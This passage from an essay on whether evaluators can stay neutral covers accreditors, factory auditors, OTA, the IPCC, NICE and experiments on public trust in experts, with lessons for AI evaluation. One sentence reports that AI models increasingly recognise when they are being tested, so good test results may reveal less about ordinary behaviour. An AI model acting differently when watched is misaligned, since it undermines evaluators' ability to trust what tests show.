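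The council then moved towards repealing the standard, although 48 of the 50 public comments it received opposed repeal. In August 2026 the ABA's House of Delegates voted against repeal. Minutes later, according to the ABA Journal, the delegates passed another resolution that let the council go ahead without their approval. MLex's *ABA Law School Accrediting Arm Repeals Diversity Standard* reports that the council repealed the standard on 8 September, hoping to keep its federal recognition.

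So far this hasn't worked. The Trump administration had already recommended withdrawing recognition from the ABA's council. A federal advisory committee deadlocked over the recommendation in September and then declined to give advice, according to Law360's *Ed. Dept. Committee Sidesteps ABA Accreditation Issue*. In November the council also relaxed its rules on online courses and full-time faculty, which critics blamed for high tuition. The final decision on recognition is due by 23 December 2026. *ABA Accreditation Decision Could Hurt Student Veterans* (Blake, 2026) explains that the council is the only federally recognised accreditor of law schools, so if it loses recognition, veterans could be unable to use their education benefits at any law school.

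In January 2026 the Texas Supreme Court took over deciding which law schools' graduates may sit the state's bar exam. Florida then opened its exam to graduates of schools without ABA accreditation, and Ohio set up an advisory committee, according to Wendel (2026) in *Why All the Controversy Over ABA Accreditation of Law Schools?*.

Middle States made peace by softening one standard. The ABA has dropped its standard altogether but has not made peace, most likely because the quarrel is about more than Standard 206. Blake describes years of Republican animosity towards the association as a whole. The Federal Trade Commission, which backed Florida's change, has a separate complaint that does not depend on the ABA's position on diversity. It argues that practising lawyers dominate the ABA and have an incentive to limit the supply of competitors.

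The council defended repeal by arguing that new state laws made a single national diversity standard impossible. A contribution to the UCLA Law Review's *ABA Standard 206 Blog Symposium* replied that the council had coped with conflicting laws before without repealing anything, and warned that repeal could undermine its mission. An accreditor that abandons a value under pressure may lose the support of people who shared it without winning over those who objected.

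### A certificate three weeks before a fire

The best-known example of factory auditing doesn't quite fit the usual account in this debate, which treats factory auditors as the opposite case, people who stuck to a checklist and missed what mattered.

Social Accountability International, an American non-profit, launched the workplace standard SA8000 in 1997. The standard is openly value-laden, with requirements on child labour, discrimination, pay, the right to join a union, and health and safety, including fire safety. In August 2012 the Italian firm RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, relying on a local company for the inspections. On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 people, many trapped by barred windows and locked exits.

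The *New York Times* headline that December began "Certified Safe". This was a fair reading, though readers often assume too much from certificates, because a certificate under a standard that covers fire safety implies that people can get out of the building. The scope was wide enough, but the finding was wrong, or at best out of date within three weeks. The exits may have been open on the day of the inspection. In 2020 a Karachi court found that arsonists had started the fire and sentenced two men to death. An audit could not have ruled out arson, but it should have caught conditions that would make any fire so deadly.

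The certifier, RINA, faced few legal consequences. A complaint against it under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies ended in 2020 without a signed agreement. Survivors and relatives sued the factory's main customer, the German discount chain KiK. A court in Dortmund dismissed the case in 2019 because they had sued too late, but KiK had agreed in 2016 to pay $5.15 million in compensation.

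### Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had checked at least two of the factories against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a scheme for European retailers. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had audited one of these the year before the collapse. BSCI and the auditors said afterwards that social audits dealt with working conditions, and that engineers and local authorities were responsible for the strength of buildings.

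This is a much clearer case of a narrow scope. A retailer told that a factory had passed a "social compliance" audit might reasonably have assumed that someone had considered whether the building was structurally safe. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which helped bring a complaint against TÜV Rheinland, said the audit report even described the building's construction as good. If so, the auditors went outside the scope they later relied on and gave readers a reason to misunderstand that scope.

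A narrow audit scope protected Bureau Veritas in court. The French firm had audited a Rana Plaza factory for the Canadian retailer Loblaw, and Bangladeshi claimants sued both companies. An Ontario judge dismissed the case in 2017, reasoning that Loblaw had hired Bureau Veritas for a limited social audit without a structural inspection, so the firm had no duty to the workers to inspect the structure. The province's appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2018.

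The reputation of social auditing suffered. Within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding agreement that sent engineers into some 1,600 factories. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour rights groups, used both disasters in *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019) to argue that social audits protect brands and fail workers, but brands kept buying them.

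But Rana Plaza is an odd example of declining to take sides, because there was no controversy over whether factories should be structurally sound. The auditors didn't assess the building's structure because they weren't engineers and nobody had paid for engineers to do it.

### Do audits drift towards what auditors can check?

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, offered a more general explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). He wanted to know why auditing had spread so fast through British life since the 1980s, into hospitals, universities and much else. His argument goes roughly like this:

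1. People want assurance about something that outsiders can't easily observe, such as whether a hospital gives good care.
2. Observing it directly would cost too much, so auditors examine the organisation's own system for controlling it, with its policies, records and internal checks.
3. Organisations learn to produce the records that auditors need.
4. The audit becomes a check on the checks, and outsiders take comfort from it without knowing how little it covers.
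5. When something goes wrong, people blame the particular auditor and demand more auditing.

Power described two side effects that audits can have: decoupling, where the paperwork has little to do with the real work, and colonisation, where the audit shapes the work so much that people start to work for the record. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is an almost pure example of the kind of audit he had in mind.

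The factory cases support Power on comfort and decoupling, but not the idea that auditors simply check what is checkable. A locked door is about as easy to check as anything in a factory. The strength of a concrete column is far more measurable than whether workers feel free to join a union, which BSCI audits did cover, and the Accord's engineers began measuring columns within about a year. Power's fuller position fits these cases better. He held that auditors and their clients make things auditable by agreeing on what counts as evidence, and that nothing is auditable by nature. At Rana Plaza they had agreed on evidence that a visitor without an engineering degree could collect in a day or two.

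According to Finkin, by the middle of the twentieth century college accreditors had moved from fixed numerical requirements towards asking how well a college carried out its own mission, and for a long time they resisted measuring what students learned. In Power's terms, they checked the system rather than the outcome. Middle States' diversity standard departed from this approach because it required something an inspector could count. Under the compromise of 1991, each college wrote its own definition of diversity, so the accreditor again checked colleges against their own documents.

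### Other explanations

At least three things other than neutrality could explain these cases, and the simplest is money. Colleges pay for their accreditation, and factories or their customers pay for audits, so the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

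The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment alone mattered. But the pollution limit, and the value judgment behind it, was the same for both groups of auditors. Only their incentives to report honestly differed. Something similar may well have gone wrong at Ali Enterprises. The same conflict of interest affects AI evaluators whom developers pay or can shut out. But this conflict doesn't explain the actions of Middle States, which was hard on two of its own paying members.

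The second rival explanation is competence, which accounts for most of what happened at Rana Plaza. Even a social auditor who wanted to judge the building's safety would have needed an engineer. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers in 66 countries and found that better-trained auditors reported more violations.

For the accreditors, the strongest rival explanation is legal dependence on the government. All three accreditors' standards decided who received public money or, for the ABA, who could become a lawyer. The table lists this dependence alongside the contested values.

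| Case | Contested value in the standard? | Public money or a licence at stake? | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle States | Yes, diversity | Yes | Government held up its recognition |
| Residency training | Yes, abortion | Yes | Congress cut the link to funding |
| Law schools | Yes, diversity | Yes | Recognition still at risk |
| Ali Enterprises | Yes, including union rights | No | The certificate was wrong |
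| Rana Plaza | Yes, including union rights | No | The audit left out the building |

Every standard in the table contained a contested value. Politicians attacked the accreditors in the three cases where a pass brought public money or a licence, but did not attack the factory auditors' values. That suggests an evaluator can hold controversial values fairly safely if nobody is required to act on its verdict, as a kosher certifier can. If governments made an AI certificate a condition of sale, its standard would presumably attract the same kind of attention as Standard 206. But diversity and abortion are more divisive in America than union rights are in Karachi, so the table can't show whether the attacks came because money or licences depended on the verdict or because of the subject in dispute.

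### The missing cases

These five cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Other accreditors had diversity standards in 1991. Finkin quotes their national council, which explained that some wanted to prepare professionals for diverse settings, some to promote fair practice, and some to prepare students for a diverse society. Few of those standards caused a national dispute. Middle States got into trouble when it used its standard against two institutions that could fight back. Nobody has a good count of the audited factories with unlocked exits and sound columns, or of the disasters that audits prevented.

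The residency accreditor took a side on abortion and still accredits the country's programmes, so taking sides doesn't always destroy an evaluator's authority. The case of the ABA's council shows that backing down doesn't reliably restore it. But five cases can't establish how often evaluators lose or regain authority, or how much credibility an AI evaluator would lose by failing a model over its answers on immigration.

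Cases in which an evaluator stayed out of a moral dispute and faced no consequences are the hardest to find, but Finkin gives one. Under the system Congress set up in 1952, racially segregated colleges were fully accredited. The regional accreditors that approved them kept the government's confidence, and the Supreme Court and later legislation, rather than the accreditors, dealt with segregation.

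## How have scientific advisory bodies kept or lost authority?

Unlike accreditors, who have to say whether a college has passed, scientific advisers can describe a problem and leave the decision to others. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave Congress options without recommending any. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research for governments, which then approve its summaries. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells the health service which treatments to fund and has published the values behind its advice.

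Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) have survived decades of political attack. Neutrality explains only part of the difference. Each body's survival also depended on how many people needed its work and whether a single government could close or overrule it.

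### Options without recommendations

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, mainly because members felt outmatched by the president's experts. The founding law, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, called for "competent, unbiased information" about the effects of new technologies. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995) recounts that early opponents called the idea "technology arrestment". When a Republican congressman wanted it understood that OTA would work for Congress and "not be making policy for it", the bill's sponsors agreed.

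In its early years, critics accused the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) of serving Senator Edward Kennedy's interests. One director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of topics to assess, which Congress disliked, and he soon left. John Gibbons took over in 1979 and kept the office out of trouble by refusing to endorse legislative proposals, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

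Political scientist Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* explains OTA's neutrality as a strategy for survival. An adviser to the president has one client and can gain by pleasing him. OTA answered to a board split equally between the parties and worked for many committees that wanted different things. Taking sides would have pleased some clients but alienated others. On this view, experts stay neutral when their institution rewards it, whatever their personal virtues.

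OTA came close to what the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. calls an "honest broker". In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he distinguishes an issue advocate, who tries to narrow a decision-maker's choices to one, from an honest broker, who tries to widen or at least clarify them. He thinks brokers are most useful when people disagree about values. If a tornado is coming, everyone in the room wants to survive, so a good forecast more or less settles what to do, but no forecast settles an argument about abortion, because the people arguing hold different values.

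But even a broker has to decide which options to include. Suppose an adviser tells a legislature that it can ban medical chatbots, license them or leave them alone. Someone who wants the state to build its own chatbot will feel that the adviser has already taken a side. Richard Sclove, an advocate of public participation in technology assessment, made a similar complaint about OTA. In a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he wrote that its work sometimes obscured "the value judgments that go into framing" a study.

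Still, the strategy worked for some time. In 1991 a joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more centrist Brookings Institution called OTA "highly credible" to members of both parties, and said this was in large part because it avoided taking firm stands.

It worked less well when a technical finding hurt one side. In 1984 OTA published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter, who judged that President Reagan's proposed missile shield had only a remote chance of giving near-perfect protection. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one part of OTA of trying to discredit the programme. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review the study, and they told him not to withdraw it. Heritage considered the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence, and four years later Senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's work on the subject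 "pernicious and distorted". Carter hadn't told Congress whether to fund the shield, but his finding was an obvious argument against funding it.

### Why did Congress close it?

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own staff. OTA cost $22 million a year. The House first voted 214 to 213 against an amendment to save part of it, and Democrats charged that the Republican leadership had ignored two members trying to vote, according to the American Institute of Physics. After an uproar, the House voted 220 to 204 to move OTA's functions to the Library of Congress. The Senate then rejected an attempt to save OTA by 54 votes to 45, and negotiators from the two houses agreed to close it, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (July 1995).

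People still disagree about the reason:

- **Duplication.** Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the bill, argued that other agencies could do the same work. He also admitted that OTA had "done a good job".
- **Slowness.** Reports could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had already decided.
- **Bias.** Many Republicans remembered the missile studies. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* considered perceived bias the main reason Republicans opposed bringing OTA back.
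- **Lack of supporters.** Cato Unbound argues that neutrality left OTA with few enemies, but also with no constituency to defend it when the cuts came.

The last explanation is the most interesting for evaluators because it implies that neutrality itself can be dangerous, and it is partly convincing. Kunkle had warned that OTA risked "becoming invisible" by dodging controversies. But Congress's other advisory agencies also avoided taking sides, and they survived, though with smaller budgets or staffs. The Congressional Research Service answers questions from individual members, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost, so a typical member would notice the loss of either within days. OTA took requests only from committees. It seems to have been expendable because most members didn't need it day to day, a problem that a neutral body can avoid.

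Cato Unbound also suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. This seems doubtful for 1995, because the party most likely to support it had just lost control of Congress. Neutrality had at least won OTA some unexpected Republican support. Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, argued for keeping its functions, and Republican senators including Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens co-sponsored the Senate effort to save it.

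Efforts to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) have had little success. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for it, but the final budget included nothing. Congress has instead built up technology assessment at the Government Accountability Office, an auditing agency that members already rely on. According to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*, the partisan divide over OTA has endured.

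### How warm is dangerous?

Two United Nations agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. Its scientists review published research and write assessments that are meant to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The scientists can tell governments what would probably happen at each level of warming, but not which level to accept.

The 1992 climate treaty tested this formula almost immediately. Governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but didn't define the word. "Dangerous" is as value-laden as "safe", so the IPCC couldn't define it without deciding how much interference was acceptable. In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC said that science could supply essential evidence, but that decisions about what is dangerous are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes".

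The scientists then gave governments as much help as they could without naming a limit. They listed five "reasons for concern", including threats to unique ecosystems and extreme weather, and drew a bar for each that turned from white through yellow to red as the temperature rose. Readers of the diagram, known as the "burning embers", can look at the bar for what they care about most, such as coral reefs or the world economy. But the scientists still had to judge where yellow became red.

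The 2007 assessment left out an updated version of the diagram after several governments objected that it was too much of a judgment. It appeared in a scientific journal two years later, and the IPCC included a nearly identical version in its 2014 assessment.

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists draw a line between science and everything else, often to protect their authority. Sheila Jasanoff, who studied scientific advisers to American regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), found that advisers and officials negotiate where science stops and policy begins. She thought advice held up better when they had room to negotiate than when everyone insisted on a strict separation. Advisers and officials can negotiate whether a diagram counts as science or policy, but not the temperature at which corals bleach.

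Politicians eventually chose the limit themselves. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they aimed to keep warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C, and they invited the IPCC to report on the lower limit. The IPCC's 2018 report projected that 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. The scientists could compare the two limits in detail without having to defend either as the right one.

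### Approval line by line

Governments also have a say in how the IPCC presents its findings. Their delegates meet the scientists for about a week and approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. Any delegation can object to a sentence, but the scientists can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole and don't edit them.

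Governments can weaken a summary this way. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, they removed charts that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead a chapter on international cooperation, complained that the result should be called a summary *by* policymakers. The scientists saw the grouping as a way to sort data, but some delegations saw it as a political claim because the charts had implications for who should pay to cut emissions. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

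In return, the IPCC gets summaries that governments find difficult to disown. In 2021 they approved one that called it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. The governments included Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters, which had fought much weaker wording in 1995. A scientific academy could have published the same statement years earlier, but without those governments' approval.

Some critics think the IPCC exaggerates. In 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused it of deception because a chapter on human influence had changed after governments met to approve the summary. The chapter's lead author replied that the changes responded to review comments and followed the rules. The critics had a better case in 2010, when the IPCC admitted that it had no good basis for saying Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Pielke has also accused the IPCC of slipping into advocacy.

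Others think the IPCC is too cautious. In a 2013 paper, the historian Naomi Oreskes and three colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In 2007, the IPCC projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because scientists couldn't yet model it well. The IPCC stated the omission, but a town planning a sea wall might have preferred a rough guess. Leaving out an uncertain danger makes a false alarm less likely but raises the risk that the wall will be too low. The scientists therefore made a choice about inductive risk, even though they never recommended a height for the wall.

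The IPCC's critics on both sides could be right about different findings, so being attacked from both sides doesn't show that its assessments are sound. Its authority has lasted, but the sociologist Gil Eyal gives a reason to expect the attacks to last too. In *The Crisis of Expertise* (2019), he argues that growing reliance on experts and growing distrust of them reinforce each other. For example, when a finding can decide whether a coal plant closes, the plant's owners have a reason to challenge the scientists.

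In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The loss of its most powerful member is serious, but more than 190 governments remain. By contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) served many congressional committees, but Congress provided all its money and could close it with a few votes.

### The price of a healthy year

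NICE can't leave the choice of an acceptance threshold to its readers, because the National Health Service (NHS) in England has to fund the medicines NICE recommends, normally within three months. Because money spent on one drug isn't available for anything else, NICE has had to decide since 1999 how much money a given gain in health is worth.

It measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in perfect health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction. Suppose patients with a certain cancer now live for two years at a quality of 0.5, which makes 1 QALY. With a new drug they would live for three years at 0.6, or 1.8 QALYs. If the drug adds £26,400 to the cost of treating each patient, then:

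extra cost ÷ extra QALYs = £26,400 ÷ 0.8 = £33,000 per QALY

NICE compares this figure with a published threshold. From 2004 the standard range was £20,000–£30,000 per QALY. Committees needed specific reasons to approve anything above £20,000, and increasingly strong ones above £30,000, so this drug would probably have failed. In 2026 the range rose to £25,000–£35,000, so the same drug could now pass on the same evidence.

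Like the threshold, the calculation contains value judgments. The quality scores come from surveys that ask the public how good or bad different states of health would be. Some critics say NICE's preferred questionnaire may give too little weight to mental illness. NICE also excludes a treatment's effect on economic productivity, which avoids favouring people with well-paid jobs but ignores something that matters to patients who want to go back to work.

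In 2002 NICE acknowledged with unusual frankness that it and its committees had "no particular legitimacy" to determine the public's social values (Charlton, 2019, *NICE and Fair?*). It set up a Citizens Council, chosen to represent the public, which met once or twice a year to discuss moral questions. With the council's help, NICE published *Social Value Judgements* in 2005, a set of 13 principles for its committees, and revised it in 2008. Under the principles, committees had to consider the fair distribution of resources as well as costs and benefits, and could restrict a treatment by age or sex only in certain circumstances. Patients who were denied a treatment could at least read the principle behind the decision and dispute it.

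### When patients protested

NICE published its values but still faced political pressure. Patients and politicians protested when it rejected several drugs for late-stage cancer in 2008. The following year, NICE told its committees to consider giving extra weight to life-extending treatments for terminally ill people. This raised the effective threshold for such drugs to about £50,000 per QALY.

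That didn't satisfy the critics. According to *The Promise and the Hype of ‘Personalised Medicine’*, the government created the Cancer Drugs Fund after a campaigner lobbied David Cameron, to pay for drugs that NICE hadn't recommended. Spending on it rose from £200 million in 2011/12 to over £400 million in 2014/15, as *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types* reports. In 2016 the government gave the funding decisions back to NICE.

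The fund is a good test of whether politicians represent public values better than an expert body does. Its founding documents assumed that the public values health gains for cancer patients up to twice as much as other gains. *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, a review of the evidence, found that people do see cancer as special, but don't consistently favour cancer patients when researchers ask them to trade one group's health against another's. The fund's medical record was also poor. Most of the 47 drug uses it covered in January 2015 rested on studies showing little or no survival benefit, according to an analysis cited in *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs*. Ministers were entitled to override NICE, but they seem to have responded to the loudest protesters, and nobody protests on behalf of the patients who lose out when money goes to cancer drugs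 instead.

NICE also came to rely more on written rules over the same years. The first manual for its medicine appraisals had eight pages of substance, and by 2018 the two current manuals had 79 and 60. Committees began applying fixed rules, such as the one for dying patients, to questions they had once discussed case by case. The historian Theodore Porter described this pattern in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), arguing that officials rely on numbers and strict rules when they are weak and outsiders distrust them, because quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". His main American example was the Army Corps of Engineers, which developed elaborate cost-benefit calculations to defend its dams and canals against powerful opponents. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, could rely more on their own judgment.

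Porter's theory fits the longer manuals well but the start of NICE's history less well, since a new and much-criticised body chose to discuss its values openly and ask citizens about them. NICE didn't keep this up. The Citizens Council hasn't met since 2015, and in 2020 NICE replaced *Social Value Judgements* with a shorter document called *Principles*. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, found that the share of the text about procedure rose from 15% to 45%, while the share about the grounds for decisions fell from 50% to 32%. In the new text, NICE promised transparency but barely mentioned several of the rules it now used to decide cases, including a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for very rare diseases. It had disclosed these rules in its technical manuals, which few patients read.

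It is also hard to know how much of NICE's authority came from openness. *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* suggests two less flattering reasons why people accept its decisions: most people don't know how NICE makes them, and NICE usually approves the treatment. It recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates.

### Ministers take over the threshold

On 1 December 2025 the British government announced that it would raise NICE's threshold, alongside a deal with the United States on drug prices. A week later it proposed letting ministers set the threshold themselves. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) argued that the threshold is "a matter of public policy", because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. Ministers would not be able to tell NICE which drugs to approve.

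Most of the 203 people and organisations that responded to the consultation opposed at least part of the plan, many because they feared political interference. The government went ahead, and the regulations took effect on 24 March 2026. A House of Lords committee complained that ministers had given too little information about the regulations' purpose, according to UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). In April, a joint committee of both Houses found that the regulations made "unusual or unexpected use" of the underlying law.

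The government has a strong argument in principle. NICE itself had admitted that it lacked the legitimacy to choose society's values. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) says the original range reflected past decisions and a "pragmatic compromise" between affordability and access, so it was not a scientific discovery. Samantha Roberts, NICE's chief executive, accepted the change, saying that in a tax-funded service "it is right that government decides on the level of health spend" (NICE, 2025).

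Many health economists think the threshold should be an empirical estimate. When the NHS pays for a new drug, it has to give up something else, and researchers can try to measure how much health is lost. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold*, estimate that producing one QALY elsewhere in the NHS costs about £13,000. If that is right, other patients lose about two QALYs whenever the NHS spends £26,000 on a drug to gain one. They conclude that the higher threshold has no basis in evidence and will damage NICE's credibility.

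The two sides draw the line between science and policy in different places, much as Jasanoff would expect, and both are partly right. How much health the NHS loses is a factual question, though a difficult one, and a minister can't settle it by issuing a direction. But measuring the loss doesn't settle the political question of whether to accept it in return for investment by drug companies. Ideally, experts would publish the estimate and ministers would explain why they chose a different number. The government's impact assessment did neither, and gave no figure for the health effects on the grounds that the new power would have no effect until ministers used it.

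The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that Karl Claxton, an economist who once sat on NICE's appraisal committee, had predicted that by 2033 the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal would have caused more excess deaths than Covid. A paper in the *BMJ* estimated 229,000 deaths by 2036. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* replied that this estimate counts the deal's costs but not its benefits, and that the same method would attribute a similar number of deaths to almost any large NHS spending commitment. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact figure, but a large spending commitment that displaces better care would still cause deaths.

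Politicians can easily override a published threshold. A minister who wants more drugs approved would struggle to change how dozens of committee members weigh evidence, but can quickly raise the threshold from £30,000 to £35,000. However, the public can see that change, and economists can estimate its cost. If NICE had kept its threshold secret, the government could have pressed for the same result in private, and outsiders would have had no figure to dispute.

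### Two climate panels for AI

Governments have copied the IPCC's approach twice for AI. One result is the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. They summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work, but they make no policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on drafts, but governments don't approve the text line by line. Bengio and the writers can therefore publish findings that a government dislikes, though a government can also more easily ignore findings it hasn't approved.

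The first edition, from January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early, weak evidence of a risk may impose rules that turn out useless, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. This is another case of inductive risk, and the report left governments to decide which mistake would be worse. The second edition added that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so evaluators may learn less from a good test result about how models behave in ordinary use.

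The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, but it still hasn't kept every government's support. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine.

The other body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are mandated to produce an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They cover AI's opportunities and risks, but not its military uses. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The first report was due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva that July.

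The panels' different remits already involve a value judgment. A government that mainly fears being left behind by AI will probably find the UN panel's list of topics more balanced, while one that fears a catastrophe may think the list dilutes the subject and leaves out the most dangerous uses.

Both panels also lack limits agreed by governments, which have helped the IPCC since 2015. Climate scientists can report on the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming because governments chose those limits. Governments have not agreed on any comparable limit for AI, such as the highest acceptable probability that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Until they do, the panels can carefully describe the risks, but an evaluator who has to pass or fail a particular model will need to get a threshold from somewhere else.

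## Does the public trust experts more when they avoid value judgments?

The neutrality trap includes the claim that evaluators who make value judgments lose trust among people who disagree with them. We can't tell from the histories of accreditors and scientific advisers whether this is generally true, because money, law and party politics affected every case. Experiments suit the question better because researchers can describe the same expert to two similar groups, add a value judgment for only one of them, and compare how much each group trusts the expert.

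Whether experts lose trust depends on what they do. Suppose an evaluator has tested a medical chatbot. The evaluator could urge people to vote for the party that promises to regulate chatbots, recommend that the government ban this one, or explain that it allowed very few wrong answers because it cares more about preventing poisonings than about saving nurses' time. People may call all three "taking sides", but endorsing a party clearly reduces trust among the other party's supporters, while recommending a policy often reduces trust very little. Stating values is closest to what evaluators have to do, but there is less evidence on how it affects trust, and the results are more mixed.

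### Endorsing a candidate

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on 4,260 American adults the following summer. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then asked how much they trusted *Nature* to be informed and to be unbiased.

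Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower on being informed than other Trump supporters did, and 0.63 lower on being unbiased. These are large effects. If trust follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.85 moves someone from the middle of the range to about the bottom fifth. Biden supporters' ratings rose by only 0.11 and 0.05, and the second increase could easily be due to chance. In an audience split evenly between the two groups, average trust in the journal's knowledge would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations.

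The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. About 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who read about the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, though by much less (0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations). Reading about the endorsement hardly changed people's opinions of Biden or Trump.

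Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. So an organisation with a reputation for staying out of politics may lose the most trust by entering it. But Zhang questioned people only once, immediately after they read the message, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts. The message also criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic, which might have reduced trust somewhat even without the endorsement.

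Another team ran a similar experiment using statements that several journals and magazines made about the 2020 election. Trust in science declined among people who learned about the statements, the researchers report in The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*. *Nature* and *Scientific American* nevertheless endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, according to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*.

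Individual scientists can also lose credibility when they post about politics. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized scientists*, asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics with different political posts on Twitter. People rated the politically neutral academics as the most credible, and the stronger the posts, the less credible they found both the academics and their research. The loss of credibility was larger among people with opposing politics. The University of Bath's *Political posts on X could harm academics' credibility, new study finds* describes the first of these experiments, in which 1,700 people also said how willing they were to read an opinion piece by the academic.

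The penalty for political expression could matter even for evaluators whose reports are strictly non-partisan, if their staff express political views. Alabrese and colleagues analysed posts by 98,000 scientists from 2016 to 2022 and found substantial political expression. The scientists they surveyed knew about the penalty but also saw benefits, and broadly agreed that scientists should limit political expression outside their expertise.

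### Recommending a policy

The best-known experiment on policy advocacy is more encouraging for outspoken experts. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. Some participants saw a post about policy options, others a general call for action, and others a specific recommendation, according to a team member's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*.

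Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson lost credibility among the 1,235 participants only when he called for new nuclear power plants; another specific recommendation did no measurable harm. This suggests that advocacy reduces trust when the policy is controversial. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later experiment with a similar result. Climate scientists who suggested education campaigns in opinion pieces became more credible than those who only gave information, but the advantage disappeared when they recommended regulation.

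An evaluator can therefore probably recommend that developers fix a model's nerve gas answers without losing much public trust, but recommending a law on political speech by chatbots is riskier. However, a single Facebook post by a stranger is very mild advocacy.

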